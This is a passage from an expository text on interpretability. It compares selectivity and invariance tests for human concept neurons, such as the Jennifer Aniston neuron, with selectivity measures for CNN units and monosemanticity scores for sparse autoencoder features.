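The cutoff for calling a feature dead should be chosen carefully in wide dictionaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a firing rate below 0.01% as an example but says the threshold should depend on the situation. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 of 34 million features were active on an average token, so the mean density was below 0.001%. At least nine in ten of its features must therefore fire on less than 0.01% of tokens,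 including any that correctly track a rare person or place. Even under Templeton and colleagues' stricter rule of no activity in 10 million tokens, a working feature for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

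## The Jennifer Aniston neuron and the test for invariance

Unlike lifetime sparseness, a test for invariance has to take into account which stimuli a unit responds to. The researcher groups the stimuli by content, for example by putting all pictures of one object together, and checks whether the unit's responses follow the groups.

Researchers did this for viewpoint in two macaques. They left ten plastic toys in each monkey's cage for several weeks, so that the animal could handle them and see them from every side, and then recorded from IT neurons while showing four views of each toy. Of the 153 visual neurons they could test thoroughly, 21 responded to all four views of one or more toys. Another 75 responded to only some views or to particular visual features. The 21 neurons tolerated changes of viewpoint but were not very selective, with a mean $a$ across the ten toys of about 0.80. The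 researchers also tested four neurons with objects the monkeys had never handled, and the responses varied much more from view to view. The monkeys had probably learned the invariance by seeing the toys from many sides.

Different views of a toy share its texture and often its colour. Two photographs of a person taken years apart may share much less, and the person's written name shares no visual features with either photograph.

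### Screening and testing

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, looked for neurons that bridge such differences. They worked with eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. The experiment had two sessions, and the researchers tried to hold the second shortly after the first, so that they would still be recording from the same units:

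1. In the screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second, in random order.
2. The researchers quickly analysed the recordings and selected every picture that had driven at least one unit. If there were too few, they added the pictures with the strongest responses.
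3. In the testing session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each selected person or thing. An average session had 89 pictures and covered 14 individuals or objects. In 18 of the 21 sessions they also showed written names.

Screening saves time, because showing seven pictures of each of 94 things six times for a second each would take more than an hour without pauses, and the researchers had about 30 minutes per session. It also gives some protection against circular analysis. A picture that seemed effective in the morning only because of random variation in firing would probably fail when the researchers measured the response again later.

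They defined the response to a picture as the median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, taken over its six showings. A response counted as significant if it was more than five standard deviations above the unit's average baseline and was at least two spikes.

For each person or thing that had driven a unit, the test for invariance compared the unit's responses to all pictures of that subject with its responses to all other pictures. A cutoff started above the unit's largest response and dropped step by step. Each step gave a hit rate for the subject's pictures and a false-alarm rate for the others. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the ROC curve. The area under it is the chance that a random picture of the subject gets a larger response than a random other picture, with ties counting as half.

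They then drew 99 random groups with the same number of pictures and computed the area for each. The unit passed if the area for the real group was larger than all 99. If the unit responded no differently to the real group than to random pictures, it would pass only about one time in 100, which gives the reported P < 0.01.

### The Aniston unit and the overall counts

The best-known unit was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired about five spikes for each of the seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and hardly responded to anything else. Its ROC area was 1.00. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and the letters "Halle Berry", but not to other women dressed as Catwoman.

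These results depend on how the researchers grouped the pictures. The Aniston unit did not respond to photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt, and the test counted those photographs among the other pictures. If it had counted them as pictures of Aniston, the area would have been below 1. Another patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers treated the two buildings as one landmark, and a unit that responded to both passed the test. Grouping by the patient's belief makes sense for a study of memory, but a researcher who grouped the pictures by building would have concluded that the unit was selective for two buildings.

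| Units | Number |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Passed the invariance test | 51 |
| Passed, and responded to two individuals or objects | 8 |
| Responded to a person or thing and its written name, but to no other name | 8 |

The 51 invariant units make up 39% of the responsive units and 5% of all those recorded. Their ROC areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. If a unit is completely silent except on some pictures of one person, its area is 0.5 plus half the fraction of that person's pictures it responds to. For such a unit, an area of 0.76 would mean it responded to about half of that person's pictures, and 0.94 would mean it responded to 88%.

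Some of the units with two preferences may each be two neurons. One electrode wire picks up several cells, and software sorts the spikes by shape. Of the 993 units, 650 were mixtures that the software could not separate further, including six of the eight invariant units with two preferences. Quian Quiroga reports in the paper's supplement, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, that the same wire recorded the Aniston neuron and a neuron that preferred the basketball player Kobe Bryant. With worse sorting, the two would have looked like one polysemantic unit.

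But a few well-separated neurons responded to more than one subject. One that responded to the Sydney Opera House also responded to Aniston with Pitt, and one that preferred the Tower of Pisa also responded to the Eiffel Tower. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that if half an hour of testing is enough to find a picture that drives a cell, the cell probably responds to other things as well, and they did not claim to have found neurons that each code for a single person.

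### What P < 0.01 covers

The 1% applies to one unit and one group of pictures chosen in advance. A typical testing session had 14 groups. If the researchers had tested a unit with random responses against all 14, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing at least once would have been $1 - 0.99^{14}$, or about 13%. About 17 of 132 such units would have passed.

They ran fewer tests than this, because they tested only individuals to whom the unit had already responded, and the average responsive unit responded to two or three pictures. But the response that led to the test also counted towards the result, so the real group started with a strong response that most random groups lacked, and the false-positive rate was higher than 1%. Some of the 51 units may have passed by chance, but chance can't plausibly account for most of them, especially given the median area of 0.94.

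A stricter test would shuffle the pictures among all 14 groups, keep the largest of the 14 areas from each shuffle, and compare the unit's largest real area with those maximums. Dividing the 0.01 threshold by 14 would also work, but it would require at least 1,399 random groups, because the smallest P possible with 99 is 0.01.

Even a corrected P value would not show why the unit responds more to the group. Seven photographs of one actress share a face shape and perhaps a hair colour, whereas seven random pictures might include a spider and a tower. A neuron tuned to a certain type of face could therefore score higher for her photographs than for any random group without representing a person. Quian Quiroga and colleagues considered this unlikely because the effective pictures were varied and included caricatures and pencil sketches. Responses to written names are the best evidence against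 this explanation, but only 8 of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to a name.

More recent work strengthens the visual explanation. Cao (2025) describes neurons that respond to groups of similar-looking faces, regardless of whose faces they are. Each neuron has a preferred region in a space of visual features, and this region predicts its responses to new faces. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* extends the account to objects in general, using data from 3,173 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that objects cluster by category in a feature space built from the activity of an earlier visual area. Visual features alone can therefore produce groups that look like concepts.

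This account would explain a second Aniston neuron reported in the 2005 supplement, which also responded to a similar-looking actress from the same television series. It would not by itself explain a response to a written name. A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by replacing the random groups with groups of different people who look alike.

### Inferring a neuron's range from 100 pictures

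A unit that responds to one picture in 100 seems extremely selective, but 100 pictures are a tiny sample of what a person can recognise. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, calculated what such data imply. They treated each response as all or nothing and defined sparseness as the share of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. Before seeing any data, they took every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the neuron then responds to $r$ of $S$ stimuli, the mean of the updated distribution is

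$$\frac{r+1}{S+2}$$

For one response to 100 stimuli this is 2/102, or about 2%, and values up to 4.6% remain plausible. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so a neuron that responded to 2% of them would respond to 200 to 600 kinds. A neuron that responded to only one person would produce the same data if that person were in the set.

A single neuron therefore provides little evidence, so Waydo and colleagues combined 1,425 units from 34 sessions. Most of the units responded to nothing, and the mean estimate was 0.54%. This implies that each neuron responds to some 50 to 150 things and that a typical picture activates about 5 million of the roughly one billion neurons in the region. When they lowered the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three, the estimate rose to 1.2%.

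The estimate has other biases. It would be too low if some of the recorded neurons have nothing to do with recognising objects, though leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised it only to 0.9%. It may be too high because electrodes cannot detect neurons that never fire during the session, and because the researchers chose pictures that the patients knew, which may evoke more responses than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues thought the upward biases mattered more and treated their estimate as an upper bound.

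They also assumed that all neurons have the same sparseness. With a sparseness of 0.54%, their model predicted about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the average was about 8, and those units responded to more pictures each than predicted. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, showed that such a mismatch is too large to ignore. They used published counts for 1,194 hippocampal units from patients who had seen an average of 97 pictures. The predictions below follow from their fitted values.

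| Pictures that drove the unit | Observed units | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 234 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 18 |

The data fit a model with two groups of neurons, in which about 6% respond to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%, much better than a model in which all neurons respond to the same percentage. The best single percentage is 0.26%, which would mean that almost no neurons respond to three or more pictures, but 32 did. The two-group model also fitted data from the entorhinal cortex well, but it fitted the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly.

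Under the two-population model, about 87% of units that respond to only one picture belong to the nearly silent majority, which lowers their expected sparseness from 2% to about 0.4%. Units that respond to two or more pictures come mostly from the active minority. Any collection of responsive neurons therefore overrepresents those that respond broadly.

Magyar and Collins still did not conclude that the nearly silent neurons each represent one thing. They pointed out that a person probably remembers hundreds of thousands or even millions of things, counting individual memories. They estimated a sparseness of 0.06% after allowing for mixed recordings. If a person remembers a million things, this means that the number of concepts a cell takes part in, multiplied by the number of concepts active at once, is about 600. One picture may well activate several concepts. The Aniston neuron later turned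 out to respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so it may have represented a memory of the show rather than Aniston herself.

They also warned that the division into two populations may depend on the stimuli used. A neuron that is nearly silent for pictures of famous people might respond often to tunes.

### The case for a distributed code

*Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* (Valdez, Papesh and colleagues, 2015) reached a very different conclusion from recordings in the same region. On average, each of the 432 well-isolated neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala encoded 26% of the objects shown. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. In the amygdala, the shares were 30% and 19%.

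Medical Xpress (2015) reports in *Visual objects are represented by a distributed network in the human brain* that patients saw pictures and names in four versions per concept, six times each, and decided whether each was a person or an animal or landmark. Only one of the 1,532 recorded neurons behaved like the highly selective neurons of earlier studies. At the rate Quian Quiroga and colleagues found, about 79 would have passed the invariance test. Papesh and her colleagues suggested that repetition explained the difference. Patients in earlier experiments had seen some images up to 50 times, and their new memories of those images could have made the neurons more selective.

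The 2005 results do not fit this explanation well. In the screening session each picture appeared only six times, yet responsive units already responded to just 3.1% of pictures, compared with 2.8% in the later session. In *Plugging in to Human Memory*, Quian Quiroga (2019) argues that neurons respond the first time a patient sees a picture of a person during the experiment, so they must already have been encoding that person. He also stresses that poor spike sorting hides selective neurons in the activity of their neighbours. However, Valdez and colleagues based their figure of 26% on well-isolated neurons, so poor sorting does not obviously explain it.

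The two sides may partly be counting different things. A threshold of five standard deviations picks out strong, rare responses, while the distributed account relies on small changes in firing across thousands of neurons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that, under a high threshold, seems to respond only to a picture of Stonehenge. That picture accounted for 45% of the spikes the neuron fired in the session. The other 55% came during 11 other pictures or between trials.

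Stimulus selection probably explains some of the gap too. Valdez and colleagues used a single session, so they could not search for effective pictures and then show more of them. But neither point clearly accounts for the difference between 3% and 26%, and the dispute remains open.

### Names, voices and sleep

Six showings per picture are enough to detect a strong response but not to tell whether two pictures produce the same response. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, used 30 showings per picture. After a screening session, they showed three pictures of each selected person or thing, along with its name written on the screen and spoken by a computer. Of 450 units, 35 responded, to a total of 47 identities.

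For 36 of the 47 identities (77%), the unit responded significantly more to the three pictures than to three random pictures of others. For only 28% of the identities, the unit passed this test and also responded to both the written and the spoken name. Invariance across pictures was therefore much more common than invariance across pictures and names.

The researchers then tested whether the strength of a unit's response depended on which picture the patient saw. When a unit responded to two pictures of the same person, the strength of its responses differed significantly in only 20% of pairs. For a picture and the written name, the figure was 35%. In the terms used earlier for monkey neurons, most of these units were tolerant in their response as well as in their preference. Thirty showings can miss a small difference, so the result is evidence that the responses were similar, but not that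 they were identical.

Equal responses do not show that a neuron represents only one person, though. In an earlier dataset from the same group, some neurons responded to pictures of different people or things, usually related ones. The strength of these responses differed significantly in 14% of pairs, about as rarely as it did between pictures of the same person. One could not tell from such a neuron's firing alone which of its preferred people the patient was looking at.

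Rey and colleagues also checked whether preselection had distorted their results. One of the three pictures of each person had driven the unit during screening. A unit that responded to at least one picture of a person responded to another of the same person with a probability of 0.78. Excluding the screening picture lowered this probability to 0.75, so the choice of picture had little effect. Other studies that select their stimuli can easily run the same check.

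The most recent large sample, from *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026), has 1,415 units from 17 patients. Of these, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers removed 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 selective units. They called 86 of these (27%) concept cells because they also responded to the written name of what the picture showed.

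| Region | Selective units | Also responded to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 (32%) |
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 (43%) |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 (12%) |

This share is not directly comparable with the 8 out of 132 from 2005, because the criteria differ. In particular, Niediek and colleagues required a response to one picture and its name, not to several pictures of the same thing. They also removed the 25 units, so every remaining unit has one preference by definition. That was reasonable for following a known preference through the night, but it means the 314 units are not evidence that such neurons usually have only one preference.

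In the same study, the patients also learned a story made from the effective pictures and then recalled it aloud. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared as feedback than before other pictures, even though nothing related to it was on the screen. The parahippocampal cells, which rarely responded to names, showed no such effect. Firing during recall is good evidence that the preference goes beyond appearance.

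### Applying the test to a feature

Researchers can apply the two-stage design and the comparison with random groups, with few changes, to an SAE feature such as one with the auto-interpretation label "Marie Curie".

1. Screening: the researcher runs the model on a large body of text and lists the topics of the passages on which the feature fires, at weak activations as well as strong ones. Suppose the list has 14 topics, including Marie Curie, her husband Pierre and radium.
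2. Testing: the researcher collects new passages on each topic that played no part in the screening or the labelling. For Marie Curie, some should use her name, some her Polish maiden name, and some only a description such as "the first person to win two Nobel Prizes".
3. Scoring: each passage gets one number, such as the feature's highest activation in it. The passages should be about equally long, because a longer one has more chances to contain a high value.
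4. Comparison: the researcher computes the ROC area for the Marie Curie passages and compares it with the areas for random groups of the same size.

Without separate test passages, the researcher would be checking the label against the same texts that suggested it. The choice of topics also matters. Passages about Pierre Curie correspond to the photographs of Aniston with Pitt, and the researcher should decide before testing whether a passage about both Curies counts as a hit.

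A model has no recording noise to average out, so different passages replace the six showings. The threshold of five standard deviations also needs replacing, because a feature that is inactive on all the baseline text has a mean and standard deviation of zero, and any activation would exceed the threshold. The researcher can instead choose a cutoff using the screening texts and keep it fixed for the test.

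A mostly silent feature can also have a P value below 0.01 while missing most of the passages about its concept. Suppose there are 14 topics with six passages each, and a feature fires on two of the six Marie Curie passages and on nothing else. A random group of six passages would contain both of those only 0.4% of the time, so the result is significant at the 1% level. The researcher should therefore report the ROC area (0.67 here) and the hit rate along with the P value. ROC area also has a weakness when the concept is rare, because a small false-alarm rate barely changes it.

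Multiple testing is a far greater problem here than it was with 132 neurons. The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues had about 12 million features that were not dead. If a researcher tested all of them on one concept at P < 0.01, up to 120,000 could pass by chance. Once the activations are stored, extra random groups take almost no compute, so the researcher can use a much stricter significance level and confirm the features that pass on a second set of new passages.

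Random groups also leave open the same alternative explanation as they did for faces. Passages about Marie Curie tend to share words such as "radioactivity" and "Paris", and a feature for the history of physics would score higher on them than on most random groups. Passages about other physicists of her time, matched for length and style, are a harder and more informative comparison.

The sampling limit is much less severe for a model. If a unit responds to none of $n$ randomly chosen stimuli, then with 95% confidence it responds to fewer than about $3/n$ of all such stimuli. That bound is 3% for 100 pictures and three in a million for a million passages. The researcher can also read the passages on which the feature fired, or have another model sort them by topic. Waydo and colleagues could only infer that a neuron responds to 50 to 150 other things, but a researcher could see most of the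 other things a feature responds to, provided they were in the text.

Even a large sample of text can miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in one passage out of 10 million, a sample of one million passages has about a 90% chance of containing none. A feature that responded to both Marie Curie and this concept would then appear to respond only to Marie Curie. Even an upper bound of three unrelated responses per million passages allows 3,000 in a billion.

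The bound also holds only for text like the sample. Screening a feature on English web pages provides little evidence about its response to medical records, private messages or a programming language that appeared later, just as showing a neuron pictures of celebrities provides little evidence about its response to tunes. Someone has to collect or write such text to test it, so the test is again limited to the cases its designer thought of.

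## Object detectors in image networks and the choice of selectivity measure

Researchers can test a unit in an image network on a million labelled photographs, compared with the hundred or so pictures a patient can look at in a session. They had done this by 2020 but still disagreed about the results. Some reported units that detect a single kind of object, some reported grandmother cells, and others described a purely distributed code. They had studied different networks and measured selectivity in different ways.

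In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several selectivity measures to the same units to find out how much the choice of measure mattered. They worked mainly with AlexNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its final layer has one unit per category by design, so they looked at the three layers before it. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 units. Leaving out the misclassified photographs made detectors easier to find, since a detector should at least respond when the network gets the answer right.

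Jeffrey Bowers, one of the team, had good reason to expect such units. He and other colleagues had earlier studied a different kind of network, trained to recall several words at once, and found units that each separated one letter or word perfectly from all the others.

### Five measures of the same units

In the definitions below, $A$ is a class of images, such as lamps, and $r(x)$ is the unit's response to image $x$.

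- **Localist selectivity.** The unit responds more to every image in the class than to any image outside it: $\min_{x \in A} r(x) > \max_{x \notin A} r(x)$. A unit either meets this standard or does not.
- **Precision among the top images.** This is the number of images from $A$ among the 60 that activate the unit most, divided by 60. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the method, asked people what the top images had in common and called a unit an object detector if the result was above 0.75. Gale and colleagues used the category labels instead of human raters.
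- **Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS).** This index is $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$, where $\mu_A$ is the mean response to the class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is the mean response to everything else. The researcher computes it for the class with the highest mean.
- **Human reading of synthesised images.** A second network generates realistic images $x^*$ that make $r(x^*)$ as large as possible, and people judge whether they show a recognisable object. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images per unit.
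- **Signal-detection measures.** For a given cutoff, let $h$ be the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Informedness is $h - f$, and the researcher reports the class and cutoff that make it largest. A stricter measure is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does.

Gale and colleagues found no unit that came close to the perfect separation Bowers had seen in the memory networks. Many units still looked highly selective by precision and CCMAS, but the highest-scoring units on these measures had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both when used to detect their preferred category.

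Precision can be so high because the photograph collection is large. AlexNet classified about 720 photographs per category correctly, so even if all 60 photographs came from one category, they would make up only about 8% of it. A unit could pass Zhou and colleagues' test with 46 photographs of lamps without responding to the other 674.

Two invented units show how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a researcher tests both on 720 images of one class and 720,000 images of other things. The quiet unit fires at 10 on 5% of the class and 0.5% of everything else. The busy unit fires at 100 on 60 images of the class and at 10 on half of all the remaining images, regardless of class.

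| | Quiet unit | Busy unit |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | No | No |
| Precision among the top 60 | About 0.01 | 1.00 |
| CCMAS | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Hit rate at the best cutoff | 5% | 8% |
| False-alarm rate at that cutoff | 0.5% | 0% |
| Maximum informedness | 0.045 | 0.083 |

The quiet unit's mean response is 0.5 for the class and 0.05 for everything else, which gives a CCMAS of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The unit does not respond to 95% of the class, and 99% of its responses are to something else. CCMAS depends only on the ratio of the two means, so it would still be 0.82 if the unit fired on 0.5% of the class and 0.05% of the rest. A unit that fired on a single photograph out of 721,536 would have the maximum CCMAS of 1 and the maximum lifetime sparseness.

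The busy unit has perfect precision among its top images, and a synthesised image would probably show the class too, because the class activates the unit most strongly. Neither result would reveal that the unit also responds to 360,000 unrelated images.

Gale and colleagues then tested units in two newer image networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that a method called Network Dissection had already labelled as object detectors. These units also had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. Network Dissection measures the overlap between the area of an image where a filter is active and the area that shows the concept. It divides this overlap by the combined area to get the intersection over union (IoU), and accepts any filter that scores above 0.04. If the two areas are the same size, a filter can pass when they share less than 8% of each.

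They concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that signal-detection measures describe single units better than the alternatives. The conclusion about AlexNet holds only for the 1,000 categories they tested, because a unit that detected wheels perfectly would look like a poor detector of cars, buses and bicycles. But the conclusion still undermines the earlier claims, which were about objects.

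### Rare concepts

Hit and false-alarm rates reveal what is wrong with both invented units, but combining them into informedness or an ROC area creates a new problem when the concept is rare. Suppose a feature has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one text in 10,000 contains the concept. If $p$ is the share of texts with the concept, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

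Among a million texts, 100 contain the concept, and the feature fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 999,900 texts, or 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 responses (0.94%) are correct. If the feature is either on or off, its scores are as follows.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.97 |
| Informedness | 0.94 |
| Correlation between firing and the concept | 0.09 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and hit rate) | 0.02 |
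| Precision | 0.009 |
| IoU (texts with both, divided by texts with either) | 0.009 |

ROC area and informedness depend only on $h$ and $f$, so they are the same whether the concept appears in half of all texts or in one of 10,000. This makes it easier to compare neurons across experiments that use different pictures, but it is misleading for someone who sees the feature fire and wants to know whether the concept is present.

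ROC area can rank two features in the wrong order for this purpose. A feature with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 has an ROC area of only 0.80, but in the million texts it would fire correctly on 60 and incorrectly on about 10, a precision of 86%.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures with two simple checks. One randomly deletes half of the concept labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow, and the other adds labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A usable measure should give a lower score in both cases. They illustrate the idea with a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is perfect for the label "pet" but also for "animal". Hit rate is perfect for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat". IoU is perfect only for "pet". (The paper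 calls precision "recall" and hit rate "precision", because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's firing.)

Only five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against hit rate as the cutoff changes. The area under the ROC curve failed, as did the difference between the mean responses with and without the concept.

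For rare concepts, ROC area can stay near 1 even when half of a unit's responses are false alarms. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 100 texts, out of a million, that contain a concept. Deleting half of the labels turns 50 of its correct responses into false alarms, so its precision falls from 1 to 0.5. The ROC area falls only from 1 to 0.99998, because those 50 texts are a tiny part of the 999,950 that now count as lacking the concept. CCMAS would hardly change either.

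Two common shortcuts also failed. The first uses only the inputs with the highest activations, as in the 60-image test. The second adds some random inputs to these. Oikarinen and colleagues list this as the method Templeton and colleagues used in their automated scoring. Random texts rarely contain a rare concept, so they are unlikely to reveal cases where the concept is present but the feature fails to respond.

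The measures that passed change with the test set. The feature with the 95% hit rate has an F1 of 0.02 in ordinary text and 0.97 in a set where half the texts contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that passing both checks is only a minimum requirement. If researchers report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the cutoff and the frequency of the concept, readers can calculate precision, F1 and IoU for whatever kind of text they care about.

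### Monosemanticity scores for SAE features

All of these calculations require someone to name a concept and label the inputs. An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers have looked for scores they can compute automatically for every feature. The three scores below measure different things, and each shares some problems with the older indices.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score for images. The idea is that the images that activate a monosemantic feature should resemble each other. A separate image network turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, giving $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$. The score is the average similarity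 over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

(The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature active on 1% of images could then never score above 0.0001, so the reported scores, which reach 1.00, must come from the weighted average that the text describes.)

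The score uses every image, so it exposes a unit like the busy one better than precision among the top 60 does. If similarity is 1 within a concept and 0 between concepts, a feature that fires equally on many images of two unrelated things scores about 0.5. A 90:10 split scores 0.82, so a rare second meaning lowers the score only slightly.

Pach and colleagues tested SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE's width. The average SAE feature scored much lower, between 0.03 and 0.23. In a survey, 71 people judged which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement rose from 56% for pairs of units with nearly equal scores to 94% for pairs whose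 scores were furthest apart. Each set showed only the 16 images that activated the unit most, so the survey supports the score as a measure of similarity among top images but not among images that activated the unit more weakly.

The comparison with the original neurons also has the baseline problem that affected lifetime sparseness. Most SAE activations are exactly zero, so unrelated images get no weight. An ordinary neuron's activations vary around some middle value, so after rescaling, a typical image might get 0.5 and a strongly preferred one 1. The many typical images then dominate the average, and the score approaches the similarity of two random images whatever the neuron prefers. The original neurons' scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. The gap is therefore good evidence that SAE features are inactive on most images, but weaker evidence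 that their preferences are purer.

The score also depends on the network used to measure similarity. For one SAE on CLIP's last layer, the average was 0.23 when the image vectors came from the network DINOv2 and 0.62 when they came from a smaller version of CLIP. With the same change, the average for the original neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) traced this to the geometry of the vectors. The average cosine similarity between pairs of images was 0.52 in CLIP but 0.07 in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, so any set of images scores as more similar with CLIP's vectors.

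Their own score, the Tversky score, needs neither labels nor a second network. It works as follows:

1. A feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above its own average in the training data.
2. Each image then has a set $B$ of active features.
3. For each feature, the researcher samples up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active and computes the overlap $|B_n \cap B_m| / |B_n \cup B_m|$ for each pair.
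4. The feature's score is the average overlap.

A feature for bird wings should have a high Tversky score, because images with wings also tend to activate features for beaks and feathers. Filus and Pokuciński tested the score on SAEs for DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, another model of images and text. Its correlation with the MonoSemanticity score across features was 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3 and 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. They also removed the feature that mattered most to a simple classifier and measured how much accuracy fell for the target category. The Tversky score predicted this drop slightly better than the MonoSemanticity score for CLIP (a correlation of 0.78 against 0.72), but slightly worse for the other two models.

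The overlap depends partly on how many features are active at once. If two images each have 10 active features and share only the one being scored, the overlap is 1/19, or 0.05. With 64 active features each, it is 1/127, or 0.008. This may partly explain why TopK SAEs with $k$ = 10 scored higher than those with larger $k$.

Neither similarity score accounts for the images that a feature misses, so, as with CCMAS, a very low hit rate does not lower either score. For example, a feature that fired on two nearly identical photographs of a koala and on no other koala would have a MonoSemanticity score close to 1.

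Both scores can also penalise invariance. The Halle Berry neuron responded to her written name as well as to her photographs. An image network might well give the two very different vectors, and they would probably activate different sets of SAE features. A neuron that responded only to one publicity photograph and its near copies would score higher. The scores therefore suit narrow visual features better than abstract concepts, and a low score could mean that a feature is polysemantic or that it is unusually invariant.

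Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, took a different approach, and theirs is the only one of the three scores tested on language models. They start from texts sorted into $k$ classes, such as four kinds of news story, and estimate the distribution $f_i$ of a unit's activation for each class. The score is the Jensen-Shannon distance between these distributions:

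$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about a value drawn from a distribution. $D$ is 0 if the unit's activation has the same distribution in every class and 1 if the activation always identifies the class.

On the news stories, the average score was 0.37 for units in Gemma 2 2B, 0.65 for features in an SAE with a width of about 16,000, and 0.71 for features in an SAE four times as wide. The order was the same in all five datasets. The score also correlated with how precisely researchers could remove one class from the model's behaviour while preserving the others. The correlation was 0.77 when they weakened only some of a unit's activations and 0.66 when they switched units off entirely.

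A unit can have a high $D$ without responding to only one concept. A unit that always fired at 1 for sport, 4 for business, 7 for science and 10 for world news would score 1. A unit that always fired for sport and never for the other three would score only 0.64 by the formula, because its output would not distinguish between those three.

Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this result by assigning a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one class. But this rule gives the same score to a feature that fires on every sports story and one that fires on a single sports story. If a feature fires on 5% of sports stories and nothing else, the formula gives 0.11 when zero activations are included, and the rule raises this to 1. Wider SAEs may have more features that fire this rarely, so part of their higher average score could come from the rule. The formula also weights every class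 equally, so the score doesn't reflect how common the concepts are outside the dataset.

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) count errors in both directions, but they score a whole SAE rather than each feature. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer space and a space between teeth. They checked whether the same SAE feature was most active on the word in both sentences, which should happen when the meaning is the same and not when it differs.

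In SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, the basic ReLU design had a higher F1 than JumpReLU and TopK, two designs meant to approximate the model's activations better at a given sparsity. So designs meant to improve approximation did not separate meanings better. Widening the dictionary improved F1 only up to a certain width. These scores should be compared with a baseline of 0.67, the F1 of an SAE that has the same top feature for every word. Such an SAE distinguishes no meanings, but it is right on all the same-meaning pairs and wrong on all the others.

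### Useful units that are not detectors

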